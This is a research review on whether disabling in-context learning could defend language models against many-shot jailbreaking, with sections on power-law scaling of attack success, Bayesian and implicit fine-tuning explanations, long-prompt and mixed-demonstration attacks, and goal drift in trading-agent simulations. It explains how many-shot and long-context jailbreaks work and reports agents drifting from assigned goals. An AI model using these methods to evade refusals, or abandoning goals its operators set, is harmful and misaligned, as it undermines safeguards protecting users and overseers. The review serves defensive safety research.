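# Disabling in-context learning as a defence against many-shot manipulation of language models

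## In-context learning, many-shot attacks and the proposal to switch the ability off

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task or a behaviour from examples in its prompt (the text that a user sends it), with no change to the model. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". A capable model continues with "au revoir", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. Researchers call each example in the prompt a shot, or a demonstration, and a prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. The ability became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers now use it to steer chatbots and to build agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

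Attackers also use in-context learning. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer anyway. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied a jailbreak in which the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request last. In their tests, five exchanges had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, describe this as in-context learning overriding safety training, with the model answering as though it were the invented assistant.

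Many-shot attacks need a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the context window held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in early 2023 and as many as 1,000,000 in some models a year later. Anthropic also calls the attack "a special case of in-context learning", which suggests switching that ability off as a defence. If a model could not learn from examples in its prompt, hundreds of bad examples should have no more effect than none.

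Disabling in-context learning might also help with problems other than jailbreaks, because a long context can change a model's behaviour even without an attacker. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal over a long context, and emergent misalignment when narrow bad examples lead a model to behave badly more broadly. The best-known cases of emergent misalignment come from fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller dataset). But *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports related changes of character from prompt examples alone, on some datasets but not others.

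### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The network splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which every layer then updates. A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Other components process each token separately. The network then converts the last token's final representation into a probability for every possible next token. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

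A prompt can change a model's internal representations but not its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how its attention heads and layers operate. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes in-context learning from in-weights learning, in which a model stores information in its weights after seeing it repeatedly in training. Research on in-context learning often focuses on two types of attention head. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, while function-vector heads output a compact encoding of the task shown in the examples.

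In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, and in-context learning emerges without anyone designing it. Safety training comes afterwards. Developers fine-tune the model on approved answers, or they ask people to compare its responses and reward the kind they prefer. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) cites evidence that this later training makes acceptable answers more likely but leaves the abilities from pretraining in place, including harmful ones. Millière likens in-context learning to a virtual fine-tuning, so examples in a prompt can temporarily undo the effect of the weight changes made in safety training. He acknowledges that the comparison rests mostly on formal results with toy models.

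### Learning from examples and reading the context

Learning from examples differs from reading the context, which means using facts or instructions that the prompt states explicitly. A model reads the context when it summarises a contract or follows a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. A many-shot attack can make a model comply through examples alone, without an instruction to do so. Anil and colleagues got answers to requests about deception by using examples from every harmful topic except deception, whereas examples about discrimination alone failed. The varied examples seem to have taught the model a general habit of compliance, while the substance of the final answer came from its weights. A defender would like to stop the model from picking up such a habit but still let it read its context, which it must do to work on a document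 or follow an instruction.

It is unclear whether in-context learning is separate from a model's other abilities, and the answer depends largely on the definition. Anil and colleagues define it narrowly, as learning from demonstrations in the prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), counts any gain on a task that comes from information in the prompt, including reasoning traces. Lampinen and colleagues use the broadest definition, under which a task calls for in-context learning whenever the best possible predictor given all the earlier observations outperforms the best one given only the current observation and its position in the sequence. That includes translating from word pairs, but also following an instruction, playing a role, matching a pronoun to its noun and repeating something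 after a delay. Disabling all of these would make the model unusable, so the proposal makes sense only for learning from demonstrations, and even that may share mechanisms with the other abilities.

Some experimental evidence suggests that one part of in-context learning can be weakened while another survives. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, distinguish copying tasks, whose answer appears in the prompt, from abstractive tasks, whose answer the model must produce from a pattern. The prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" calls for "Cairo", a word it does not contain. When they trained models with much less pressure to copy, copying became far worse and the abstractive ability survived. A defender would want the opposite result, because copying is close to reading the context, while working out a pattern from examples is close to what a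 many-shot attack exploits.

### The case for aiming at the mechanism

Many defences respond to what an attack looks like, which an attacker can easily change. Anil and colleagues swapped the labels for user and assistant, translated them into another language, and replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes altered the attack's starting point but had little effect on how fast it improved with added examples. They measured the attack by the negative log-likelihood of a harmful response, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that response, so a lower value means a likelier response. The curve of this value against the number of examples has two parameters. The intercept reflects how unlikely the harmful response is at the start, and the exponent reflects how fast added examples make it likelier. Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but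 left the exponent unchanged, so a longer prompt still worked. They write that a developer would ideally "reduce the exponent close to 0", so that no number of examples would teach the model harmful behaviour. They meant this only for harmful behaviour, whereas disabling in-context learning altogether would flatten the curve for everything the model can learn from examples in a prompt.

Theory also gives a reason to distrust defences that only make bad behaviour unlikely. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, which has weight α. It proves that if the two are distinct enough, some prompt brings out the bad behaviour however small α is, and that the prompt length guaranteed to be sufficient grows only with log(1/α). Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles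 log(1/α). The proof builds on a theory of in-context learning in which the prompt shifts the balance between the components. It would not cover a model whose balance did not shift, which is perhaps the best argument for disabling in-context learning itself.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that it cannot keep dangerous knowledge out of reach while users can put the missing piece back through the prompt. In their toy case, a model has lost the concept of a tiger but still has the concepts of cat, size and stripes, so a user can define the tiger again in a sentence. They think models need limits on their reasoning that no prompt can lift. Removing the capacity to learn from examples would not stop users from restoring knowledge this way, because a model without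 that capacity could still read a definition in its prompt and use it.

The most serious objection, which Anil and colleagues raise themselves, is that the defence could also make models less useful. They found that performance on harmless tasks improves with added examples along the same type of curve as the attack, which they take as some evidence of a related mechanism. They warn that if the same circuits serve both, protecting a model without compromising its general in-context learning "may prove challenging". The curves alone cannot establish that the circuits are shared, because the same researchers found two distinct mechanisms in a simplified mathematical model that both produce curves of this type. Millière takes the stronger position that the same capacity to learn flexibly in context makes these models both useful and vulnerable. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025)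 likewise links more sophisticated in-context learning to greater vulnerability.

Some safety methods also depend on examples in the prompt. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), a few harmful demonstrations made jailbreaks more successful, and a few demonstrations of refusal made them less successful. A model that could not learn from examples would lose this protection along with the vulnerability. Developers can also shorten the context window, which Anthropic calls the simplest way to prevent many-shot attacks entirely, though it prefers a solution that lets users keep the benefits of long inputs. Disabling in-context learning would be worthwhile only if it reduced the model's usefulness less than a shorter context window would.

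### Three forms of disabling

A developer who wanted to disable in-context learning could not easily identify which part of the model to remove, because researchers do not agree on how in-context learning works. Mao, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call the mechanism unclear. Anwar and colleagues describe two rival accounts, one in which the model retrieves patterns it learned in pretraining and one in which it runs something like a learning algorithm inside the network.

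The least drastic option is to switch the ability off while the model runs, using ablation, which replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, with zero or with its average. The weights don't change, so the developer could restore the ability for a trusted customer or a particular task. Researchers have tried ablation on jailbreaks other than the many-shot kind. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reduced harmful compliance by removing selected heads and mostly preserved benign behaviour. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) made a jailbreak less successful by zeroing heads that favour continuing the text over refusing.

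Permanent removal changes the trained model. Pruning deletes weights, neurons or attention heads. Unlearning trains the ability away, and model editing makes a small targeted change to the weights, usually to alter one fact or behaviour. It is uncertain whether these methods can remove a general ability as they can a fact. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* argues that most skills rest on information that unlearning could remove, with Python programming as the example, and a comment on the post *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* suggests the same about GPT-4's coding knowledge. Python has a recognisable body of training text, but Lampinen and colleagues trace in-context learning to dependencies that run through language as a whole, so there is no obvious set of documents to unlearn.

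A developer could instead train a model in which in-context learning never forms, or forms only weakly. Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying during training. Anwar and colleagues cite work in which in-context learning faded under prolonged training and was replaced by in-weights learning. They also cite a finding that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with answers, makes a model's prompt less likely to override what the model learned in training. The strength of in-context learning can therefore change, but changing it in pretraining means building a new model.

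### Three tests and two attackers

The usual measure of whether a defence stops the manipulation is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given attack. A low rate at one prompt length proves little, because a defence that only raises the intercept leaves the model open to the same attack with a longer prompt. A test therefore has to cover many lengths. Negative log-likelihood is also useful because it can show a change even when successes are too rare to count.

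Collateral loss is damage to abilities that the intervention was not meant to affect. The most important of these to monitor is the model's ability to read its context, but even a method that spared it would still prevent the ordinary use of examples, such as showing a model what format to answer in.

Whether an attacker can restore in-context learning depends on their access to the model. Some attackers can only send prompts. Applications such as ChatGPT do not let users insert the invented turns of dialogue that the plain many-shot attack requires, but Anil and colleagues needed only a developer's programming interface. Other attackers can fine-tune the model, through a service that the developer offers or because the weights are public. Millière cites a study in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-answer pairs gave a violation rate above 99% on held-out tests. An attacker who can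 fine-tune does not need a many-shot prompt, so disabling in-context learning would barely slow them down. Reversal still matters, because a customer's innocent fine-tuning might restore the ability and expose the model again to people who can only send prompts.

No published study appears to have disabled in-context learning in a language model and then tested the model against many-shot attacks. The closest thing to a proposal comes from Anwar and colleagues, who ask how understanding the training pipeline could lead to techniques for modulating the ability, and expect that such control might reduce some safety risks. *In-Context Learning*, a survey of the subject from an alignment perspective, describes no attempt to disable it. The evidence on the proposal is therefore indirect, and comes from attacks on models with intact in-context learning, experiments that weaken the ability without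 running the attack, and interventions against other jailbreaks.

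## How attack success grows with the number of examples

Anil and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking on five models from 2023: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. In some tests, they used harmful requests, such as ones about weapons or disinformation. In others, they used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, where the harmful answer is the one a person with the trait would give. They also asked harmless questions and tried to make the model reply with insults.

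The attack worked on all three kinds of test. On harmful requests to Claude 2.0, the researchers lengthened the prompts to nearly 70,000 tokens without the success rate levelling off. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful behaviour. Another part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separate code and HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The attack succeeded more often than any other jailbreak in that benchmark.

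### The power law

Success grew so regularly that Anil and colleagues could describe it with one formula:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful response. C sets the curve's starting height (the intercept), α is the exponent, and K is the curve's lower bound. This α is unrelated to the mixture weight α in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. If K is zero, each doubling of n divides the NLL by 2^α, and the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

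The number of examples an attack needs depends strongly on the exponent α. Suppose K is zero and we count the attack as successful once the NLL falls to 1, where the model gives the harmful response a probability of about 37%. The attack then needs C^(1/α) examples.

| C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 0 | The attack never works |

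Doubling C makes the attacker's prompt four times as long, which is only a minor obstacle, while halving α makes it 64 times as long. With α at zero, the NLL stays at 8 however many examples the attacker adds, and the probability of the harmful response stays at about 1 in 3,000. Safety training mostly raises C, and Anil and colleagues found that this was also true of training models on the attack itself. Disabling in-context learning would be intended to lower α instead.

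A partial reduction of α may not be enough, because Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept, C. When α is 0.25, the attack needs 4,096 examples, slightly more than the 4,000 that fit in a context window of 1,000,000 tokens if each example takes 250 tokens. But if another jailbreak halved C to 4, the attack would again need only 256 examples. Reducing α to zero would stop the examples from contributing to the attack, but another jailbreak could still lower C to the point where no examples are needed.

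Anil and colleagues write that raising the floor K could stop the attack, as an alternative to lowering the exponent. If K were 5, the probability of the harmful response could never exceed about 0.7%. However, they saw no significant change in K in any of their training experiments.

Larger models also tended to have larger exponents when Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, because the larger models learned faster from the prompt. In the invented example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces the number of examples needed from 64 to 16. The results come from one family of models, but they suggest that the attack could become easier as models grow.

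Anil and colleagues found the same type of curve on six public test sets of harmless knowledge and reasoning tasks. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fitted a power law to the errors of video models. In one case, the error fell by 5.9% with each doubling of the number of examples, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09.

Flattening the curve may take little away from ordinary users on tasks that a strong model already does well. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on mathematics and science problems with hundreds of examples than with a few, partly because it made more formatting errors. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), which tested prediction from tables of data, going from 8 to 512 examples improved OpenAI's o3-mini by about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by about 4.7%, while a model trained specially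 for the purpose improved by more than 15%. These results suggest that the hundredth example is often worth more to an attacker than to an ordinary user. They don't show that a model could manage with no examples, because the comparisons start from a few.

### In-context learning as Bayesian updating

One explanation for the power law treats the model as a Bayesian learner, which starts with a degree of belief in each of several hypotheses (the prior) and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do this without anyone training them to. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so working out what kind of document it is helps a model predict the next word. When a prompt contains examples, the model works out what they have in common in the same way. Xie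 and colleagues trained small models on artificial text with this kind of hidden structure, and in-context learning appeared both in transformers and in an older type of network.

In a many-shot attack, the two hypotheses are roughly that the assistant in the text refuses harmful requests and that it complies with them. Suppose safety training has left the odds of the compliance hypothesis at one to a million, and each harmful example doubles them. The odds are about one to a thousand after 10 examples, about even after 20, and about a thousand to one in favour of compliance after 30. Someone who saw only the answers would notice almost no change over many examples, and then a sudden shift to compliance.

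In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, this change happens at a prompt length of about log(1/prior) divided by β, where β measures how much evidence an average sentence carries. The researchers tested this on a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't extract the model's hidden ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. They estimated from their measurements that the switch would happen at three sentences, and the model lost its good behaviour at about that length. However, the bad behaviour they tested was being disagreeable, so the result is weak evidence of how many examples it takes to get help with a weapon.

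They also estimated that β was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out, because it separates good and bad behaviour more sharply.

Plain Bayesian updating fits the power law badly. The table below gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful response in the two invented examples, using C = 8 and α = 0.5 for the power law. For the Bayesian learner, the probability of the harmful response is set equal to the learner's belief in compliance.

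| Examples | Power law | Plain Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 1.3 | Less than 0.000001 |

Under the power law, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is divided by about 1.4 each time the number of examples doubles. Plain Bayesian updating predicts that the NLL falls linearly until the odds are about even, then quickly approaches zero. In real models, the NLL falls much more gradually, over hundreds of examples.

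Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by giving later examples less weight. In their model, the total evidence grows with the number of examples raised to a power below one. If it grew with the square root, for instance, the 20 doublings in the invented example would take about 400 examples. They repeated the personality tests of Anil and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples, and their predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities on held-out data. But they chose the form of the discount to match the power law and fitted its size to the data. Bayes' rule doesn't explain why a model should give its hundredth example less weight than its first.

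Their experiments also included activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal representations to encourage or discourage a behaviour. They model the log odds of the behaviour as the sum of the prior, the steering and the evidence from examples. Steering against a behaviour therefore works like lowering the prior. The attacker needs more examples, but each one still raises the odds of the behaviour. To stop attack success from growing with the number of examples, a defender would have to reduce the weight of the evidence to zero.

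Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula directly from Bayes' theorem. For two hypotheses, the probability of the next example after n examples is

[ρ₁ p₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂ p₂^(kn+1)] / [ρ₁ p₁^(kn) + ρ₂ p₂^(kn)]

where ρ₁ is the prior for the behaviour that the examples show and ρ₂ the prior for the alternative. Each p is the probability that a hypothesis gives to such an example. The coefficient k measures how efficiently the model learns from each one. If k is zero, n drops out and the probability stays at ρ₁p₁ + ρ₂p₂, its value with no examples at all. In this formula, disabling in-context learning means setting k to zero, while safety training can change the priors or the model's knowledge of each behaviour.

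Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the posterior probability still rose to its maximum, and many-shot jailbreaking still worked. In toy models, heavier training also changed the model's knowledge of the unwanted behaviours. Suppressing an unwanted behaviour took more training in larger models.

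Across seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the formula's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. On artificial text, it was better at predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5% of the points. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. They measured errors in raw probabilities, where a change from 99.9% to 99.99% is tiny, although it divides the NLL by ten. The formula could therefore fit closely by this measure and still fit poorly in the part of the curve where plain Bayesian updating goes wrong.

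A more basic objection is that language models may not be Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner whose data can come in any order must have the martingale property, which means that its predictions should not drift on average when it learns from further data generated from those predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate this property. They may still behave enough like Bayesian learners for the formulas to be useful.

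If the Bayesian account is roughly right, a model without in-context learning would keep its prior under every attack. However, the account treats all text in the prompt as evidence, including instructions, definitions and ordinary prose. The theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* likewise applies to any text that is typical enough of the bad behaviour, so a model that ignored examples but still read prose could still drift. To avoid the theorem entirely, the model would have to stop updating on its prompt, which would make it useless.

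### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

The other main explanation is that examples in a prompt act like a temporary round of training. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) trained small transformers on simple regression tasks, which involve fitting a curve to points, and found strong evidence that they solved the tasks by a version of gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard method of training neural networks, and each step changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The transformers did this while processing a prompt, even though their own weights stayed fixed.

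In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a gradual change inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, as the number of harmful examples grew. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request and recorded the model's representation of the last token. They then plotted these representations in two dimensions, chosen so that ordinary harmful and harmless prompts fell in different regions. With one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts, which the models refuse. With 16, it lay entirely among the harmless ones, and the points for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell between the two in order.

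Their theory starts from an equation for how each token c_i in the prompt affects the layers that follow an attention block:

W_i = W_(i−1) + [W_(i−1) ΔA(c_i)] A(rest)ᵀ / ‖A(rest)‖²

W_(i−1) is the weight matrix before the update and W_i the matrix after it. A(rest) is the output of the attention block when its input is only the later tokens and the request, and ΔA(c_i) is the change in that output when token c_i is included. The new weights are the old ones plus a correction that has the same effect as the token. Multiplying both sides by A(rest) shows this, because the right-hand side becomes W_(i−1) [A(rest) + ΔA(c_i)], the result that the old weights give when the token is present. The stored weights never change, but reading a token can be described as adjusting them because the calculation is the same.

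This is true of any token in any prompt, so on its own it doesn't show that harmful examples push a model in the direction that harmful training would. *Learning without training* (2025), which developed this view of weight updates, proves an exact match with one step of gradient descent, but only in a simplified linear setting. For real models, Chen and colleagues rely on a first-order approximation. They write the effect of N examples as a small training step and keep only the part of the resulting change that is proportional to the size of the step:

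change in representation ≈ −(η/N) × (sum over the examples of ∇Z · ∇L)

Here η is the size of the step, ∇L is the direction in which training on an example would change the weights, and ∇Z translates a change in the weights into a change in the representation of the request. They assume that η is small enough and the model smooth enough for the remaining terms to be negligible.

Neglecting this term is a strong assumption for an attack that uses hundreds of examples and reverses the model's behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' formulation, the term contains a sum over the examples, so it should grow as the prompt gets longer. The approximation also assumes a training step and derives its consequences, so it doesn't show that the prompt causes such a step. And because the formula averages over the examples, a hundred similar ones should move the representation about as far as ten, unless η also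 grows. The measured drift is therefore good evidence that something accumulates inside the model, but weaker evidence that the process is fine-tuning.

Other researchers have questioned the gradient-descent account more generally. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) challenges extending it from small purpose-trained transformers to pretrained language models, and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) re-examines the same claim.

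The simple versions of both theories also can't explain why the order of the examples matters. A Bayesian learner that adds up evidence, or a model that sums the effects of training on each example, should reach the same result in any order. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) rearranged the same kinds of examples and found that compliance with harmful requests varied by about 35% in Gemma 4 31B, 19% in Llama 3.1 8B and 13% in OLMo 3.1 32B. More elaborate versions of either theory could allow for this, since real training also depends on the order of the data.

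Under the implicit fine-tuning account, a defender could try to block the update that the examples cause, or cancel it with an opposite one, as Chen and colleagues try to do with a single safe example. Blocking has the same drawback as under the Bayesian account, because every token that affects the answer causes an update, including the tokens of a contract that the user wants summarised. Neither theory identifies a separate process for learning from examples that a developer could switch off without stopping the model from reading its input. Such a process may still exist, but the evidence for it would have to come from experiments on the network's components.

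### Long prompts without harmful examples

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found that attack success depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of examples. It tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families on 50 clearly harmful requests. To separate the two effects, it used sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples that were all the same length. Success rose sharply as prompts neared the maximum of 128,000 tokens. These results cast doubt on both theories, which assume that a long prompt is dangerous because of its harmful examples.

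The content of the examples mattered little. Harmless questions and answers weakened the Llama models' refusals at least as much as harmful ones did, and even meaningless filler text worked. Attack success often peaked between 512 and 1,024 tokens, fell, and then recovered near the maximum length, instead of rising steadily as a power law would.

Most of these tests added an instruction designed to weaken the model's refusals, so the results need some caution. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, although success still tended to rise near the maximum length. Following an instruction also depends on reading the context, so the experiment may partly have measured how well a hostile instruction works in a long prompt. The tests also measured success rates rather than NLL, so their curves are not directly comparable with those of Anil and colleagues.

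In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 80 HarmBench requests to test the effect of long harmless text. The text was related to the subject of the request but did not contain the answer. They compared this method with a many-shot attack on the same models.

| Model | Success with no added text | With long harmless text | With a many-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
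| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

On Llama and Qwen, harmless text did more damage than harmful examples. On Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, text length had a small effect and harmful examples had a large one. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but the success rate fell slightly, and Shah and colleagues think the long text made it worse at carrying out the requests. The many-shot attack achieved nothing on Qwen and was less successful on Mistral than asking directly, so it may not have been a strong version.

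Long prompts seem able to weaken refusal even without harmful examples, though how much they do so seems to depend on the model and the text. Shah and colleagues also tried irrelevant text on Llama, and it had far less effect than related text of the same length. They suggest that related text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, while the model largely ignores irrelevant text. This explanation is hard to reconcile with *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, where meaningless filler was effective, though the hostile instruction may account for some of the difference.

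Disabling in-context learning would probably not prevent failures caused by the length of the prompt, because a model that is distracted by a long text, or whose safety training covered mostly short prompts, has not learned anything from examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures from Shah and colleagues imply that an attacker who could no longer use the many-shot attack at all could do better by switching to harmless text. A trial of the defence would therefore need a control in which harmless text of the same length replaces the harmful examples. Without one, researchers might conclude that the disabling method had failed when the length of the prompt had caused the problem.

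### Mixed examples and newer models

Dai and Patel provide the most direct evidence that length alone does not explain attack success. They mixed examples of an assistant answering harmful requests with examples of it helpfully answering ordinary ones. They tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, using 4 to 128 examples. If a model learned only that assistants comply, both kinds of example should have had the same effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, compliance generally rose with the proportion of harmful examples, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

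Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added ordinary ones, which also made the prompt longer. Compliance with harmful requests fell in Llama and Gemma, did not change significantly in OLMo, and rose very slightly in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. If length were the main cause, compliance should have risen clearly in all four. But their prompts were shorter than the longest ones in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. Dai and Patel cut each example to 2,000 characters, so 128 of them come to roughly 64,000 tokens at most, and the sharp rise in that paper's experiment came at about twice that length. Examples may matter most in prompts of moderate length, while length itself may matter only near the limit of what a model can handle.

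The effect of ordinary examples also depended on training. Adding them made an early version of OLMo, trained only on approved answers, more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect disappeared after the next stage of training, which used comparisons between better and worse answers. Dai and Patel infer that the early model had not fully separated being helpful from answering any request. This suggests that training can change what a model learns from the examples in its prompt without removing its ability to learn from them.

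Another of their experiments is relevant to whether a defender could stop a model from learning to comply with harmful requests while still letting it learn harmless things from the examples. They started every example answer with the same short phrase and checked whether the models copied it. When the phrase was neutral, Llama used it in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had learned the format of the examples without learning to comply. Gemma almost never copied the format when it refused but often did when it complied. At least in Llama, then, learning a format and learning to comply are partly separate, as selective disabling would require. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether different components of the model are responsible.

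GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with harmful requests stayed low at every number of examples up to 128. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI had trained it to resist many-shot attacks, so a developer may be able to get good protection at these lengths without disabling in-context learning. But they counted refusals and did not measure NLL, so we can't tell from their results whether the model has a lower exponent or only a very high intercept. If only the intercept is high, a long enough prompt would still work.

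Attacks that use only a few examples can still work on newer models. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, a report from the security vendor Adversa AI, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) used such an attack to get harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 24% of HarmBench requests, compared with 0% when they asked directly. A shorter context window would not stop this kind of attack. Disabling in-context learning might, if the attack works through in-context learning as Polyakov and Kuznetsov believe.

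## Experiments on goals and character changed by context

Disabling in-context learning would prevent goal drift or a change in a model's character only when examples cause it. An agent's record of its own actions can serve as a set of examples, but the same context usually also contains arguments, facts and instructions, and few experiments separate their effects.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

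Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of an invented firm's investments. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each simulation step covered a quarter of a year, in which the agent received prices and messages and then bought and sold shares. Some shares suited the assigned goal and others a competing one, such as maximising profit. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

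The researchers compared each test with a baseline run that contained no competing goal, and calculated two scores:

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio that suited the competing goal. An agent that invested 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test would score 0.2 for drift through action. Negative scores count as zero.

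In one setting, agents received emails and news articles over 30 quarters that contained arguments for the competing goal but no instructions to change. Agents with the goal of profit scored 0.51 to 0.93 for drift through action, and those with the goal of cutting emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful system prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal, significantly reduced the drift in every case.

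Removing the ability to learn from examples would probably not have prevented this drift, because the pressure came from arguments that the agent read. It might even have made the drift worse. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents can keep to their goal under pressure by repeating what they did in earlier quarters. An agent that could not learn a pattern from its own past actions would have to resist the emails afresh each time.

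In another setting, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and to switch to cutting emissions once the firm had met a financial target. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly, through inaction, after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

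To test whether the agents drifted because the instruction was so far back in the context, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than in the original experiment, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score, and it rose only a little as the message got longer.

The rival explanation was that the agents were matching the pattern of their earlier actions. To test this, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with nonsense. An agent that continued the pattern would write more nonsense, buy nothing and receive the maximum drift score. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies and tended to be greater in models that had drifted more in the original experiment. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike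 and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

Neither test settles what disabling in-context learning would do. Repeating nonsense is a form of copying, but to adopt profit as a goal from a record of trades, the agent must infer what the trades have in common. An intervention could stop one without stopping the other. The repeated token may also have been too easy to ignore, like the irrelevant text in the tests by Shah and colleagues, so real trading records might still cause some drift just by being long.

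### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Arike and colleagues also swapped the agents' histories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not drifted through action in any of 240 runs with a change of goal, but it did when it continued a history produced by GPT-4o mini. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) extended this work to models from 2025. They told agents to maximise profit and sent them messages in favour of cutting emissions for 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted, while every newer model showed little or no drift.

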